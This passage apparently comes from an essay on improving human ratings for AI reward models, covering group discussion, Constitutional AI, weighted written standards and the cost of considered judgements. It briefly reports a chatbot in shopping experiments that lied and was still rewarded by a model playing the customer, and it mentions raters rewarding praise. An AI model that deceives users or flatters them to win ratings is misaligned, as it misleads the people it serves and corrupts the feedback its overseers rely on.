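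Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who put an opinion together on the spot. Discussion suits these raters because it can bring up several considerations at once, so their ratings depend less on which one they happened to think of.

But discussion may create an opinion without improving it. Everyone can end up relying on whatever consideration the first confident speaker raises. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members partly different information about candidates for a post. The groups tended to discuss what everybody already knew, and often failed to identify the candidate who was best on the full information.

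Raters who have talked to one another also stop making independent mistakes. If n raters each have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the error left in their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The average of ten independent ratings with σ = 2 has a typical error of 0.63. If discussion raises the correlation between the raters' errors (ρ) to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the typical error rises to 1.22, which is worse than averaging four independent ratings. Discussion would have to cut each person's typical error from 2 to about 1 to make up for that correlation. It could still be worth doing if it removes a bias that all the raters shared.

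Five people who discuss an answer for 20 minutes use 100 minutes of their combined time, compared with 15 minutes if each gives a three-minute rating. The new proxy is also the outcome of one particular conversation. A developer can check how much that matters by giving the same answers to two separate panels. If both panels' judgements move in the same direction, the panels have probably learned something about the answers. If they move in opposite directions, the result may depend on who spoke first.

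### Written standards in place of votes

A developer can write down what makes an answer good and have a model or an expert use that description to judge answers, instead of improving each vote. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and its verdicts replace human votes in training the reward model. Liang and colleagues cite research that found training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback.

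A written standard can address a bias that raters share, provided the people writing it know about the bias. If raters enjoy praise and would keep rewarding it, the writers can specify that praise should not count in an answer's favour. A model can also apply the standard a million times at little cost and without getting tired.

Some standards require almost no judgement. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean entirely in lower case. The developer generates one answer with that instruction and one without it, prefers the answer that obeys, and checks the result with a few lines of code. He reports that in narrow areas like this, automatic comparisons can be better training data than judgements of quality. A principle such as "be kind but honest" requires more judgement, because whoever applies it has to decide what to do when kindness and honesty conflict.

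If a standard gives each quality a weight, the people who write it decide how much one quality counts against another. Suppose one answer scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for kindness, and a second scores 7 and 9. With 70% of the weight on accuracy and the rest on kindness, the second answer wins by 7.6 to 7.5. With 80% on accuracy, the first wins by 8.0 to 7.4. A handful of people at a company can therefore change which answer wins without asking any users. They can also make mistakes that a vote might have exposed, as OpenAI may have done when it told raters to reward humility.

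Publishing the standard lets outsiders argue with it. According to Lambert, labs normally don't publish their detailed instructions for raters. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and, since 2024, a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Lambert complains that outsiders still can't check how the training data connects the published text to the model's behaviour.

A model that applies a standard can also lack the information it needs. In the shopping experiments, the language model that played the customers did not have the specifications, so it rewarded the lying chatbot just as a trusting person would. An expert with time to check would do better, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about GPT-4o before its release. But experts are expensive, so a developer can have them judge only a small sample, and they interpret the standard differently.

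### Considered judgements still differ

All four methods give the developer better ratings, but fewer of them for the same money when people do the work. Suppose a quick rating has noise with a standard deviation of 2 and a shared bias of 0.5, while a considered one takes 20 times as long but has noise of 1 and a bias of 0.1. For the price of 20 quick ratings, the developer gets one considered rating, and the average of the quick ones is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.67 against 1.0. For the price of 1,000 quick ratings, the developer gets 50 considered ones, and their average is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.17 against 0.50. A reward model combines ratings of many similar answers, so a large project may be closer to the second case.

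A reward model trained on considered ratings will still make errors that an algorithm can exploit. A sensible compromise is to train mostly on quick ratings and use considered ones to find where the quick ones are wrong.

Reflection also shifts the source of disagreement from noise towards taste. Suppose raters' scores vary because of noise, with a standard deviation of 2, and taste, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Taste then accounts for 36% of the variance. If careful thought halves the standard deviation of the noise and leaves taste alone, people agree more than before, but taste now accounts for 69% of the remaining variance. Railton expected this sort of result. He saw no need to assume that fully informed people would all have the same interests, because people differ in their constitutions and circumstances.

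In the student-aid example, the students from high-income families already know that the grant isn't for them, so more information would not change their vote. On reflection, some might accept a small nuisance for the sake of students who need the money, but an adviser concerned only with each student's own good would give them no reason to. If none of them do, the considered vote is still 80% to 20% against including the aid information, and the choice of pooling rule matters as much as before.

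Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority to decide such cases. He suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, and a formula would require measuring how strongly people feel, which ordinary comparisons do not record. Where people's considered wishes conflict too much, his proposed AI would leave the question open for them to decide later. A chatbot can't do that when a student asks about paying for college, because its answer will either mention the grant or leave it out.
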